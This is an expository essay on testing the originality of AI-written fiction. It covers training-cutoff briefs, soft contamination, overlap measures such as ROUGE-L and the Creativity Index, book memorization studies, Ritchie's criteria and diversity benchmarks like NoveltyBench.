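A model's training data contains nothing from after its training cutoff. Benchmark makers already use this date for factual questions. AntiLeakBench, for example, automatically builds questions from facts that changed after the cutoff. A tester can do the same for fiction by asking for a story about a more recent event, such as last month's flood in a particular town. The tester can then prove from the dates that no story about that flood is in the training data, which is a much firmer guarantee than a prompt writer's confidence that nobody has thought of an idea before.

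Setting a story around an event after the model's training cutoff rules out stored text about that event only if the tester knows the real cutoff and switches off web search. The model can still draw on text about similar events. For a story about last month's flood, it can reuse the many flood stories in its training data, including the stubborn old man who won't leave his house.

Recent events also give human writers an advantage. They have read the news and may have had their own kitchens flooded, while the model has never encountered the event. The tester can reduce this gap by giving both sides the same page of facts. But the more detailed the page is, the more of the story's material comes from the tester.

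These briefs also work only for a limited time. Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that developers soon absorb newly published test data into training sets, and that constantly changing tests make progress hard to track. If a 2027 model scores better on 2027 briefs than a 2025 model did on 2025 briefs, the newer briefs may have been easier. The tester can avoid this problem by running the old model on the new briefs, if its developer still offers it.

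### An author's unpublished work

An unpublished manuscript is an even better source, because the author can say who has seen it. The novelist Vauhini Vara used a book she was still writing. She had been reporting on the work of Tuhin Chakrabarty, a scientist who fine-tunes language models on authors' complete works, and she persuaded him to let her compete with one. According to The Common Reader's *The Quiet Revolution That Is Rendering Us Illiterate*, the researchers trained a model on her published writing and then gave it summaries of four passages from the unfinished novel. The model wrote its own version of each in her style.

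Vara then asked a group of readers, including the novelist Karan Mahajan, to identify which passages were hers. Mahajan is a longtime friend who knows her work well, and a mutual friend expected him to do much better than the others, but he couldn't tell her passages from the model's. In Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, Vara said it hurt her sense of originality that a model could imitate a book she hadn't published. She prides herself on doing something new with every project and would have been less surprised by a good imitation of her first novel.

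The passages had probably never been online, in which case the model can't have copied them. But Vara's summaries told it what happened in each one, so she had done the inventing. The model showed that it could extend her style to new material. That is impressive, and it may also mean that her new book sounds more like her old ones than she thought.

The readers' confusion is weaker evidence than it seems, because Vara chose passages she thought would be tricky, including a couple she felt could pass for AI. There were also only four passages. Even a reader who judges each passage correctly 70% of the time will get all four right only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24), and adding more readers doesn't make up for having so few passages.

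Few testers know a novelist willing to share an unfinished book, and such material runs out quickly. Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that testing a model through its developer's servers can expose private test data. Vara's method limits this risk because the model needs only the summaries, not the passages.

### Soft contamination

All four kinds of brief protect against a stored answer to the same brief. They do much less about soft contamination, which can raise scores even when the test items are new. The most thorough evidence comes from reasoning and programming tests. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for near-duplicates, meaning items from which a model could learn everything it needs to solve a test item, however different the wording. For example,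 one test exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that does this by a different method, with different variable names.

The team searched all of the data from the later stages of training and a random 1% of the much larger data from the first stage, about 260 gigabytes in total. They converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and picked out the training items closest to each test item. They then used a language model to check whether each pair matched. On 190 pairs that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model rarely mistook an unrelated pair for a duplicate, but it missed up to 30% of one kind of true duplicate. The real numbers are therefore probably higher than the reported ones.

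Spiesberger and colleagues found near-duplicates in Olmo's training data for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Olmo's developers had filtered the data to remove test items, but such filters mostly detect shared wording. The best filter that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed only 6.5% of the near-duplicates they had found.

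To test how much near-duplicates in training data raise scores, the researchers ran training experiments with MuSR, a reasoning test whose problems are told as short narratives, such as murder mysteries. They wrote near-duplicates of half the problems and trained Olmo 3 on them. Its accuracy on the other half, which it hadn't trained on, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. Training on texts that were merely similar to the test problems made little difference. In a more realistic experiment, they mixed in four near-duplicates of each problem per 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate. Three models then scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other half than the same models trained without the near-duplicates.

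The team calls this shallow generalization because the models improved on MuSR but not on a related test of detective puzzles. That comparison is weak, since Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles. The gains also varied widely. Near-duplicates of logic puzzles barely helped, and one set made the model worse. Near-duplicates of the Python exercises also improved its score on a different programming test, so there it may have learned something useful.

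These percentages don't carry over to fiction, where there is no correct answer to learn and it isn't clear what would count as a near-duplicate. The nearest equivalent is probably a story with the same events in a different setting, as when *West Side Story* retells *Romeo and Juliet*. The result on the untouched problems still matters to anyone who draws briefs at random, because a developer who trains a model on thousands of ten-element stories may raise its score on every future ten-element brief.

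Spiesberger and colleagues recommend testing models on a second benchmark from the same field. For fiction, that could be a set of briefs in a very different form, such as letters from an editor who wants a story for the winter issue. If a new model is much better than the old one at the ten-element briefs but no better at the letters, it has probably learned the ten-element format.

### Datasets that resist contamination

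Al-Lawati and colleagues think benchmark makers shouldn't count on keeping their data out of training. They propose publishing it as questions that a model can answer but can't learn from.

Their idea relies on a difference between training a model and writing with it. When a model reads a prompt, it computes sets of numbers for each token and stores them in a cache. It needs only this cache and one more set of numbers for the last token to continue the text. But training requires the words themselves, because the loss formula from the first section compares each prediction with the token that really came next. A benchmark maker could therefore publish the cache and withhold the words.

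This works only if reconstructing the words from the cache is impractical and a model gives much the same answers from the cache as from the words. There must also be a way to translate the cache for other models, because each represents text in its own way. The researchers admit that none of this is fully secure. Attackers have already recovered text from the caches of models with an older internal design, though the same attacks work much less well on many newer ones.

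A story brief seems to suit the scheme because it is a single prompt with a separate output, but the human writers in a comparison can't read a cache, and neither can readers who want to check that a story fits its brief. The stories also reveal their briefs, since anyone who reads three stories about a lighthouse keeper who receives her own obituary can guess what the brief was. Translating the cache requires the inner workings of both models, so only the developers of the leading closed models could do it for those models, and the scheme is supposed to guard against these developers.

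Some of the proposal's more modest parts also apply to fiction tests. Al-Lawati and colleagues want each dataset to come with a description and some sample items in plain text. A fiction tester can publish a few retired briefs so that outsiders can judge what kind of test it is. They also suggest running the same models on the original and protected versions of a benchmark to check that both measure the same thing. A tester who replaces old briefs with new ones should give some models both sets for the same reason.

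Their criticism of rewording applies even more strongly to fiction. They report that models often recognize reworded questions from training on similar ones. If a tester changes the lighthouse keeper to a railway signalman, a stock plot about loneliness and a mysterious letter will still fit.

### New briefs and old stories

A new brief rules out a stored answer but doesn't guarantee an original story, because models tend to reuse the same names and subjects. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models using five prompts and found that 11 words turned up in 88.3% of them. The words included the names Elias, Mara and Elara, along with lighthouses, clockmakers and librarians. A lighthouse keeper is therefore a poor subject for a test.

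These words aren't common in published literature or in the data from the first stage of training. Hamilton and Mimno traced them to preference data, the examples of better and worse outputs that developers use to teach a model what people like. So a tester who searched every published novel for the source of Elias and his lighthouse would probably conclude that the model had invented him.

Stories by different models also tend to resemble one another. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) gave people three stories written to the same prompt and asked which of two was closer in narrative to the third. When the third was by a model and the choice was between a human's story and one by a different model, people picked the other model's story 91.1% of the time. This part of the study used only 28 sets of stories, and the prompts came from Reddit,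 so the models may have seen them in training. Still, the models included recent ones such as Claude Opus 4.6, and a larger automated comparison found a similar pattern. Telling the models what to avoid, or making their choice of words more random, did little to reduce the resemblance.

The instructions may matter less than one would expect. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote 20 versions of the instructions for a story, and the stories' scores for unusual plot elements hardly varied from one version to another. All the versions asked for the same thing, however, and a strange brief might have a larger effect.

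A tester can find out how much a brief affects the story by changing the strangest element in the brief. The model writes ten stories about Reilly and the pterodactyl and ten about Reilly and an angry bear. If readers can't sort the stories into the two groups when the animals' names are blacked out, the pterodactyl made no difference to the plot.

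## Checking the output for copied text

A story written for a completely new brief can still contain sentences from a published book. A tester can find them by comparing the story's wording with a large collection of existing text. Testers can count the overlap in several ways, which can give completely different results for the same two texts.

### How to measure overlap

The most direct method is to look for shared word sequences. Software strips out capitals and punctuation, lists every run of five words (or some other number) in the story, and looks up each run in the collection. A 400-word story contains 396 five-word runs. When a run matches, the software extends it in both directions until the two texts differ, which gives the full length of the shared passage. The length matters because a short phrase like "at the end of the" appears in thousands of books, while two writers almost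 never produce the same 40 words in a row by chance.

Span coverage is the share of a text's words that lie inside a matching span. Suppose the minimum span is five words, and a 400-word passage shares separate spans of 12, 7 and 6 words with existing books. Coverage is then 25 / 400, or 6.25%. With a minimum of ten, only the 12-word span would count and coverage would be 3%, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret without its minimum. A stolen 25-word sentence and five clichés of five words each would give the same coverage, so the tester should report the longest span too. The tester must first exclude phrases from the brief, since any writer may repeat them.

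ROUGE-L allows gaps between the matching words. Chin-Yew Lin published the ROUGE measures in 2004 for evaluating automatic summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts, the longest list of words that occur in both in the same order, whatever comes between them. Take these two sentences:

- The keeper read her own obituary at breakfast.
- The keeper quietly burned her obituary after breakfast.

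The longest common subsequence is "the keeper her obituary breakfast", which has five words. In its usual balanced form, for texts of m and n words, the score is

ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

Here that is 10 / 16, or about 0.63. The longest unbroken span is two words, "the keeper", so span coverage with a five-word minimum would be zero.

ROUGE-L works well enough for short texts but is a poor detector of copying in long ones. Two unrelated 400-word stories will score well above zero because they share a long subsequence of words like "the", "and" and "she". ROUGE-L can also miss real copying. Suppose a model ends its own 400-word story with the first 40 words of a 400-word passage. A shared subsequence that includes all 40 can't include anything else, because nothing comes before them in the original and nothing comes after them in the copy. If the rest of the two texts share a subsequence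 of 70 common words, ROUGE-L uses that one instead, and the score is about 0.18 with or without the copied words.

### Why the test needs a human baseline

All these measures also find matches in stories that weren't copied, because people use stock phrases. To tell whether a model's overlap is unusual, a tester has to compare it with the overlap in human stories written to the same briefs.

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, made this comparison with the models of the time. They took 1,000 story prompts from Reddit and stories people had written in reply, then gave the models the same prompts. All the human stories were newer than the models' training data. The team searched ten terabytes of web text for exact matches of at least 50 characters, or roughly nine words. The median human story had no match,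 and OpenAI's GPT models were the only family that equalled this. On average, the models' stories overlapped with the web text more than the human stories did.

Some of this overlap comes from memorized training text. When Aerni and colleagues asked models for news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before the training cutoff as for later ones. If the models were only repeating stock journalistic phrases, the date of the event should have made little difference.

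An unchecked human baseline can also make a model look better than it is. In the same study, the median human film review had no overlap, but the average was over 7% because some reviewers had plagiarised. A tester who took that average as normal would accept a model that copied 7% of its text. The human stories therefore need to be checked for plagiarism too, and now also for help from chatbots.

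For models too, averages don't show the worst cases. Across all the kinds of writing that Aerni and colleagues tested, about 2.5% of outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about one in 10,000 contained a match of 1,000. A test with 60 stories would almost certainly miss a 1,000-character match. Instructions to be creative reduced the average overlap but didn't prevent occasional very long copies.

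### The Creativity Index

*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Creativity Index, the overlap measure mentioned in the first section. (The Lu whose team later tested the index is a different person.) The index measures how much of a text someone could rebuild from snippets of existing web pages. The harder the text is to rebuild, the higher the score.

The calculation starts from L-uniqueness, the share of words that don't lie inside any matching span of L or more words. This is simply 100% minus span coverage with a minimum of L. For the 400-word passage with spans of 12, 7 and 6 words, it works out as follows:

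| Minimum span (L) | Words in matching spans | L-uniqueness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 | 25 | 93.75% |
| 7 | 19 | 95.25% |
| 8 to 12 | 12 | 97% |
| 13 or more | 0 | 100% |

The index adds up L-uniqueness over a range of values of L. For L from 5 to 12, this passage would score about 7.68 out of 8. Adding the values avoids choosing a single minimum length, and it makes long copied spans lower the score more than short ones, because they reduce L-uniqueness at more values of L.

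The team also ran a version that counts near-matches, which are snippets on the web that use different words with similar meanings. This catches a model that borrows a sentence and replaces words with synonyms, such as "large" for "big".

In October 2024, Lu and colleagues reported that professional authors scored 66.2% higher than language models on average. The gap was 115.3% for speeches, 52.2% for novels and 31.1% for poems. Counting near-matches raised the gap for novels to 102.5%, so the models' wording was less original than exact matches alone had indicated.

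The models in that comparison, such as ChatGPT and LLaMA 2, are now obsolete, and the set-up may have exaggerated the gap between humans and models. Each model continued from the opening sentence of an existing work, which may have made it more likely to recall that work or similar ones. The human authors were also a strong group. Writers differ a lot, and *The Hunger Games* scored 35.4% higher than *Twilight*, which is about two-thirds of the gap between humans and models for novels. A tester could make a model look good or bad by choosing which novelists to compare it with.

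The reference collection causes an error in the other direction, because text copied from a private source looks original. Lu and colleagues searched about 900 million web documents and acknowledge that this may inflate the scores of models that trained on private data. GPT-4's training data was newer and partly private, so they compared its stories with text by three other models instead. Human authors still scored 30.3% higher. This comparison measures how much GPT-4 sounded like other models, but it can't identify which books any of them had copied.

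### How much models remember

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues measured how much text from books a model can reproduce. They reported results for three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1) and 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors, including *The Handmaid's Tale*, *Gone Girl* and *Sapiens*. They gave a model a description of what happens in each passage of a book, had it write the passage 100 times, and compared all the results with the whole book. A word in the book counted as covered if any of the 100 attempts matched a span of at least five words that included it. Phrases already in the description didn't count.

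Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.36%, and its longest unbroken span was 26 words. The coverage figure pools 100 attempts, so it can't be compared with the coverage of a single story. One attempt must have covered between 0.07% and 7.36% of a book on average, depending on how often the attempts matched the same phrases. A hundred people working from the same descriptions would also match some of the author's phrases, so some of the pooled coverage may be due to chance.

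The team then fine-tuned the models on other books, and coverage reached 85–90% for some books held out from that training. The longest reproduced span was more than 460 words. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels reproduced text by more than 30 other authors, so that text must already have been in their weights.

As a control, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on machine-written stories instead. Coverage barely rose, and there were almost no long spans. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, had about the same effect as fine-tuning on Murakami. So the kind of text seems to matter more than the writing exercise, though the team ran both comparisons on just one test book, *The Handmaid's Tale*.

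Finding no copied text in a model's ordinary output is therefore poor evidence that the model hasn't memorized a book. The result also doesn't apply to a fine-tuned version of the model, which needs its own check.

Coverage was higher for popular books, with a correlation of 0.70 between coverage and the number of ratings on the website Goodreads. A model is therefore probably less likely to recite an obscure novel, such as the forgotten 1974 paperback, than a famous one that readers would recognise. This is mildly reassuring, but nearly all the books in the study are well known, so we don't know how far the pattern extends.

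### Why a web search isn't enough

For each book, Liu and colleagues took the 50 longest spans that the models had recalled and looked for them in two collections of web text, each of about four trillion tokens. They found no match in either collection for about 61% of the spans, or for about 90% of those longer than 150 words. Yet 80 of the 81 books are in at least one of two well-known collections of pirated books. A tester who searched only the web for exact matches would have passed most of this copied text as original.

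The 90% figure depends heavily on requiring an exact match. When the search ignored capitals and punctuation, only about 13% of the spans longer than 150 words were missing, because many of the passages were on the web with small differences, such as a comma in a different place. Ignoring these differences is therefore the easiest way to improve a web search, but the search will still miss some long passages. It will probably miss more from little-known novels, since fewer people quote or post them online.

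Testers can address this by searching books as well. They can buy the most likely sources for a particular brief, such as the best-known novels in its genre, or ask a library with a large scanned collection to run the search, though neither method covers every possible source.

### What the style-emulation study checked

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* needs this check more than most studies because it fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of individual authors. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers held one passage out of the fine-tuning data and had the model write its own version from a description of that passage. Readers then compared the model's version with versions by trained writers. The researchers reported no verbatim copying and ROUGE-L scores of 0.16 to 0.23.

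Those scores compare each output with the held-out passage only. Any copied span is also a common subsequence, so a score of 0.23 for two 400-word texts means that no copied span was longer than 92 words. That rules out a lightly edited copy, but would allow several copied sentences. The researchers also checked for verbatim overlap by hand. The model rarely repeated wording from the held-out passage, and when it did, they had it write a new version before showing the text to readers. The scores therefore describe the texts that readers saw, and don't show how often the model copied.

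Checking the output against a single passage misses text copied from elsewhere in the author's work, which Liu and colleagues found to be common. Of the spans longer than 20 words that their fine-tuned GPT-4o reproduced, 39.9% came from a different passage than the one they had asked for. One excerpt from Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in response to 23 different descriptions.

The style-emulation study's supplement includes a broader check, which compares each output with the books of the author it imitates. Of the 30 outputs, 25 shared at least one phrase with those books. The output in the style of Kazuo Ishiguro had the highest overlap, at 10.2% of its words. The one in the style of Colson Whitehead shared 30 words in two phrases, so at least one phrase was 15 words or longer. Some of the matching words also came from the descriptions, which makes these figures too high.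 Even so, "no verbatim copying" is true only of the held-out passages.

We can't tell whether 10.2% is a lot without the same figure for the human writers, who had 20 excerpts by the author to refer to as they wrote and may also have borrowed a few phrases. A fuller check would apply the same count to their versions and search other authors' books. It would also include many outputs per author, because a model that copies only occasionally can still produce an output with no copied text.

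### The passage from *The White Book*

One of the held-out passages comes from Han Kang's *The White Book*. In it, a 22-year-old woman goes into labour alone in early winter. She boils water to sterilise a pair of scissors, sews a tiny gown from white cloth and gives birth. She begs the baby not to die, but it dies about two hours later.

The fine-tuned model's version tells the same story in different words. The mother in Han Kang's text repeats "For god's sake don't die", while in the model's version she murmurs "Live, please live". According to the supplement, the output shares only one five-word phrase with Han Kang's books, which makes up 2.5% of the output's words.

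Some of its details are still suspicious. In both the original and the model's version, the cloth is white, the mother wraps the baby in swaddling, and the baby's eyes open before it dies. Three trained writers wrote versions of the scene from a description, and none included any of these details.

The matching details have at least three possible explanations. *The White Book* may have been in GPT-4o's original training data, years before the researchers held the passage out of the fine-tuning data. The model may have picked up the details from the rest of the book, which repeatedly returns to the baby's death and was presumably still in the fine-tuning data. It may also have produced them without drawing on the book, since white cloth and swaddling are unsurprising at a birth, and a version by Claude, without any fine-tuning, also has a white gown. Nobody has tested which explanation is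 right.

A model may have seen a passage before fine-tuning, even if the passage was held out of the fine-tuning data. Ruling this out requires an unpublished passage, like the ones from Vauhini Vara's unfinished novel.

### Copied plots

Measures of wording miss copying when a story takes its plot from a book but changes every sentence. Suppose a model moves *Rebecca* to a Martian mining colony, where the second wife of a mine owner finds that the housekeeping robot is still devoted to the first. Span coverage could easily be zero. Even the Creativity Index's near-matching wouldn't help much, because it compares short snippets, not the order of events across a whole story.

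There is some evidence that models remember plots even when they don't reproduce the wording. Liu and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o, before fine-tuning, sometimes supplied details of a book that weren't in the description. For example, it set the opening of Sally Rooney's *Normal People* in a kitchen, which the novel mentions but the description doesn't. This is weak evidence, because the description mentions chocolate spread, and most people would guess a kitchen from that.

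A tester can look for borrowed plots by reducing each story to an outline without names or setting and comparing it with outlines of published books. For the Martian story, the outline might be "a new wife lives in the shadow of the first, whom a servant still worships, until she learns how the first wife really died". People who know a genre well can do the same from memory, and may notice similarities that a search wouldn't find.

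It is hard to decide how much similarity counts as copying. "Two people fall in love despite their families" fits *Romeo and Juliet* and thousands of other stories, and nobody would call them all copies. Several unusual events in the same order are much stronger evidence of copying than a familiar premise. Human stories written to the same brief are again the best guide. If a third of them share a twist with the AI's story, the twist probably came from the brief.

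### Ritchie's criteria

In *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (2007), the computer scientist Graeme Ritchie proposed a more systematic way to compare a program's output with its sources. He called the existing works that influenced a program its "inspiring set". For systems that learn from examples, *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) includes the relevant training material in that set.

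His 18 criteria combine this comparison with two human ratings, typicality and quality. Typicality is how recognisable an item is as an example of its kind, such as a story, and quality is how good an example it is. On this view, an untypical story of high quality is more creative than a typical one of equal quality.

Suppose a system writes 100 stories and five of them are already in its inspiring set. Readers rate 38 of the other 95 as good, and 19 of those 38 as untypical. If R is the set of results and I is the inspiring set, the share of results that are new is

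1 − |I ∩ R| / |R| = 1 − 5/100 = 0.95

where the vertical bars mean the number of items in a set and I ∩ R is the set of items in both. The share of all results that are both new and good is 38/100, or 0.38. The share of the new results that are good and untypical is 19/95, or 0.20. Each of these corresponds to one of Ritchie's criteria, and he leaves it to the tester to choose which criteria to use and what scores to require.

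The criteria count a story as a copy only if it is identical to something in the inspiring set, so changing one word would make it count as new. Ritchie describes how this limited an early application of the criteria to a program by Pablo Gervás, which wrote Spanish verse using a single sixteenth-century sonnet as its inspiring set. None of the program's 168 outputs was identical to an item in the set, so the criteria about copying provided no useful information. Gervás suggested that very close imitations should count as copies too, and Ritchie agreed. For a novel, a tester would need to replace the identity test with something like span coverage or a comparison of outlines.

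A more serious problem for language models is that ten of the 18 criteria require the inspiring set, and most developers keep their training data secret. Ritchie anticipated part of this problem, conceding that these criteria would be hard to apply when nobody could define exactly what the set contained, as when it consists of everything a program's designer has read. The other eight use only the ratings for typicality and quality, so a tester could apply them to any model, but they can't detect copying.

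Replacing the inspiring set with whatever books and web pages the tester can get may make the share of new results too high but never too low, because the smaller set may lack some of the copied stories. In the example above, a tester whose collection included only two of the five copied stories would report 0.98 instead of 0.95.

A tester can estimate the size of this error using a model whose training data is public, such as Olmo 3. The tester searches both the real data and the substitute for matches with the model's stories, then counts the copies that the substitute misses. This estimate may not hold for a closed model with a larger private training set, but it is better than assuming that the error is zero.

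Developers of closed models could also run the search themselves on a tester's stories and report the matches without handing over the training data. Google can evidently compare a model's output with at least some books already, since Liu and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro often returned an empty response along with the name of the book it had been about to recite and the position of the text. To check that the developer reports matches honestly, the tester could include a few passages copied from books that are almost certainly in the training data, without telling the developer, and see whether they are flagged.

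## Measuring originality across many outputs

A story can pass every search for copied wording and borrowed plots even if the model writes the same story every time. Suppose a tester asks a model for a story about a piano tuner who finds a letter inside a piano. In the story it writes, the letter is from the tuner's late mother, who once owned the piano. The prose is good, no earlier book has the twist, and readers enjoy it. But when the tester gives the model the same brief another 99 times, the letter is from the late mother in every story.

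Each of those 100 stories would pass any test applied to one story at a time, so a tester can detect mode collapse only by comparing them. The model may still have written one original story, since the twist was new the first time, but the tester could not claim that it writes many.

### Turning variety into a number

To measure variety, a tester gives a model the same brief many times, in a fresh conversation each time so that it can't see its earlier answers. Software then converts each story into an embedding, as in the search for near-duplicates of test items. The usual measure of how close two stories are in meaning is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between their embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing to do with each other. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance, and the variety of n stories is the average distance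 over all pairs:

average distance = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))

where eᵢ is the embedding of story i and the sum runs over every pair. Ten stories make 45 pairs.

The other common method is to group the stories that have essentially the same plot and count the groups. In the invented example below, three models each write ten stories about the piano tuner, and readers give every story 7 out of 10. Stories with the same plot are 0.1 apart. Stories with different plots are 0.3 apart for model B and 0.5 for model C, which alternates between a romance and a murder.

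| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Stories per plot | 10 | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 5, 5 |
| Distinct plots | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Average distance | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

All three models would score equally on a test of single stories, although model B has six plots and model A has one. Model C scores higher than model B on average distance, because two very different plots can outscore six moderately different ones.

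Counting plots ignores how often each one comes up. A model that used one plot in 95 stories out of 100 and five others once each would also score six. The effective number of plots corrects for this. It is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of stories with plot i. Six equally common plots give 6, model B gets about 5.5, and the model that used one plot 95 times gets 1.3.

Ten stories per brief are enough to expose severe repetition. If a model uses one plot half the time, that plot will appear at least three times in about 95% of ten-story samples. Ten stories can't show how many plots the model has, because rare ones may not appear. The tester should also compare stories written for different briefs, since a model may give a ghost story and a heist the same ending.

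### Sameness within one model

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) sorts a model's answers to each prompt into groups of similar answers and counts the groups. The researchers wrote 100 of the 1,100 prompts and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. Some prompts ask for stories or riddles, and others ask for a car recommendation or the roll of an imaginary die. Two answers count as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different names count as one. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a small model to sort the rest. The small model agreed with human labels on 79% of test pairs (the appendix gives 71%), so individual counts are rough.

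Twenty models answered each prompt ten times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 distinct answers per prompt, and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. Small models gave more varied answers. Within the Gemma 2 family, the average fell from 5.66 for the smallest version to 3.03 for the largest.

The benchmark also has a score that combines variety with quality. It imagines a user who reads the answers in order and, after each one, asks for another with probability p, which the researchers set at 0.8. For k answers,

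utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ × uᵢ

where uᵢ is the quality of answer i from 1 to 10, or zero if it repeats an earlier answer. Model A from the example would score 1.57, because only its first story counts. Model B would score about 5.1 if its six plots first appeared in positions 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10. Ten different stories of the same quality would score 7.

For a human baseline, eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they had written. Their answers varied more than those of most models, even though all eight worked or studied at the same institution. Instructing three leading models to give unique answers hardly increased the variety. Leaving a model's earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one increased it much more, to roughly the human level for all three. These models could evidently produce other answers, but seldom did without their earlier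 ones in the conversation.

This comparison sets eight people against one model asked eight times. That is a fair test of whether the model could replace several different authors, but not of whether it is as inventive as one author, because a novelist remembers her last book and takes care not to repeat it. A fair test of that would have one person write several stories for the same brief and let the model see its own earlier stories too.

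### Sameness between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that using several models would add less variety than a publisher might expect. Its main analysis used 100 open-ended queries from real users, with 50 responses per query from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to a query had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

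The team also pooled all 1,250 responses to each query and picked the 50 that were most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight different models; they would all have come from one if every model had its own way of answering. Two Alibaba models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Jiang and colleagues found similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 between randomly paired responses, but this is a weak baseline for judging a similarity of 0.8 because most random pairs answer different queries. For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, took responses by 43 of the original study's models and measured pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity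 was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the team identified different ideas.

Some similarity remains after this correction. In one of the original experiments, 61.2% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. Newer models show the same problem. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors on 12 topics from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between metaphors from the same model.

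Counting how often each idea appears gives a clearer picture than measuring similarity. When the 15 models wrote 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses compared it to a river, though some responses contained several metaphors. Other ideas included a sculptor, a pickpocket, a weaver and many that appeared only rarely. The high share of rivers doesn't by itself show that the models are less varied than people, because people have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and perhaps 80% of them would do so too.

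Nobody knows, because neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot but abandoned it when they suspected that language models had written most of the "human" answers.

Both studies also used texts much shorter than most stories. For fiction, Thennal and Hatzel's comparison is better evidence that models resemble one another, because people judged whole stories against a human-written alternative.

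A model could score well on variety without having more ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one measure of the spread of the pooled embeddings more than tripled. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance, although the most common idea's share did fall somewhat. A developer could therefore raise an embedding score by training a model to vary its vocabulary and sentence structure. Embedding a short plot outline of each story, instead of the story itself, would remove much of this effect.

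### Tests borrowed from psychology

Psychologists have measured the variety of people's ideas for decades, and AI researchers have borrowed several of their tests. The table shows what three of these tests measure and the easiest way to score well on each.

| Test | Typical task | What it scores | Cheapest way to do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking | Say what would happen if people could no longer sleep | Number of ideas, number of kinds of idea, rarity and, in older versions, detail | Write a longer answer |
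| Alternative Uses | List unusual uses for a brick | Mainly how unusual the uses are | Repeat rare uses from published studies |
| Divergent Association | Name ten nouns that are as different as possible | Average embedding distance between the words, times 100 | Memorise one good list |

None of these tests involves writing a story, but they became popular because they are quick and allow comparison with large numbers of people. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) gave the Divergent Association Task to many models and compared their scores with those of 100,000 people in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*. Several leading models beat the human average, but none beat the average of the more creative half of the people.

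In the same study, the word "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, even though 70% of its lists included "microscope" and 60% included "elephant". People's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. This test of divergent thinking scores each list separately, so it can miss mode collapse completely. A model could give the same ten words every time and still get a high score.

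This hardly matters with people, since each person takes the test once and few have studied the answers, but language models may well have studied them. *CREATE* (Wadhwa, Singha Roy and colleagues, 2026) warns that models have often seen the standard test items in training, and *Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) cites evidence that GPT-3 could reproduce material from psychology journals and test manuals. The set of items is also small. *CREATE*'s own trial of Alternative Uses had only five objects.

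New items would fix the leak, but developers could still tune their models to the scoring rules. The formula for Divergent Association is public, so a developer can compute the score after every change to a model and keep whatever raises it. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) did something similar when it altered the weights of six models and selected, for each one, the settings that raised its Divergent Association score most. The paper discloses this and reports human ratings of the altered models on other tasks, which is the right check, but a developer trying to climb a leaderboard has no reason to do the same.

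*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) found that, of the tests it compared, Divergent Association best predicted how models did on creative-writing benchmarks. But the score could easily stop predicting those results once developers train for it, because learning to put "microscope" next to "jealousy" is much easier than learning to write a story.

### Why one novelty score isn't enough

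*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines these tests with others. It tests 17 models on eight tasks: the three from psychology, three in creative writing, one in mathematics and one in programming. Each of its 17 metrics measures quality (whether an output does its job), novelty (how far it departs from existing or ordinary answers) or diversity (how much a model's outputs differ from one another).

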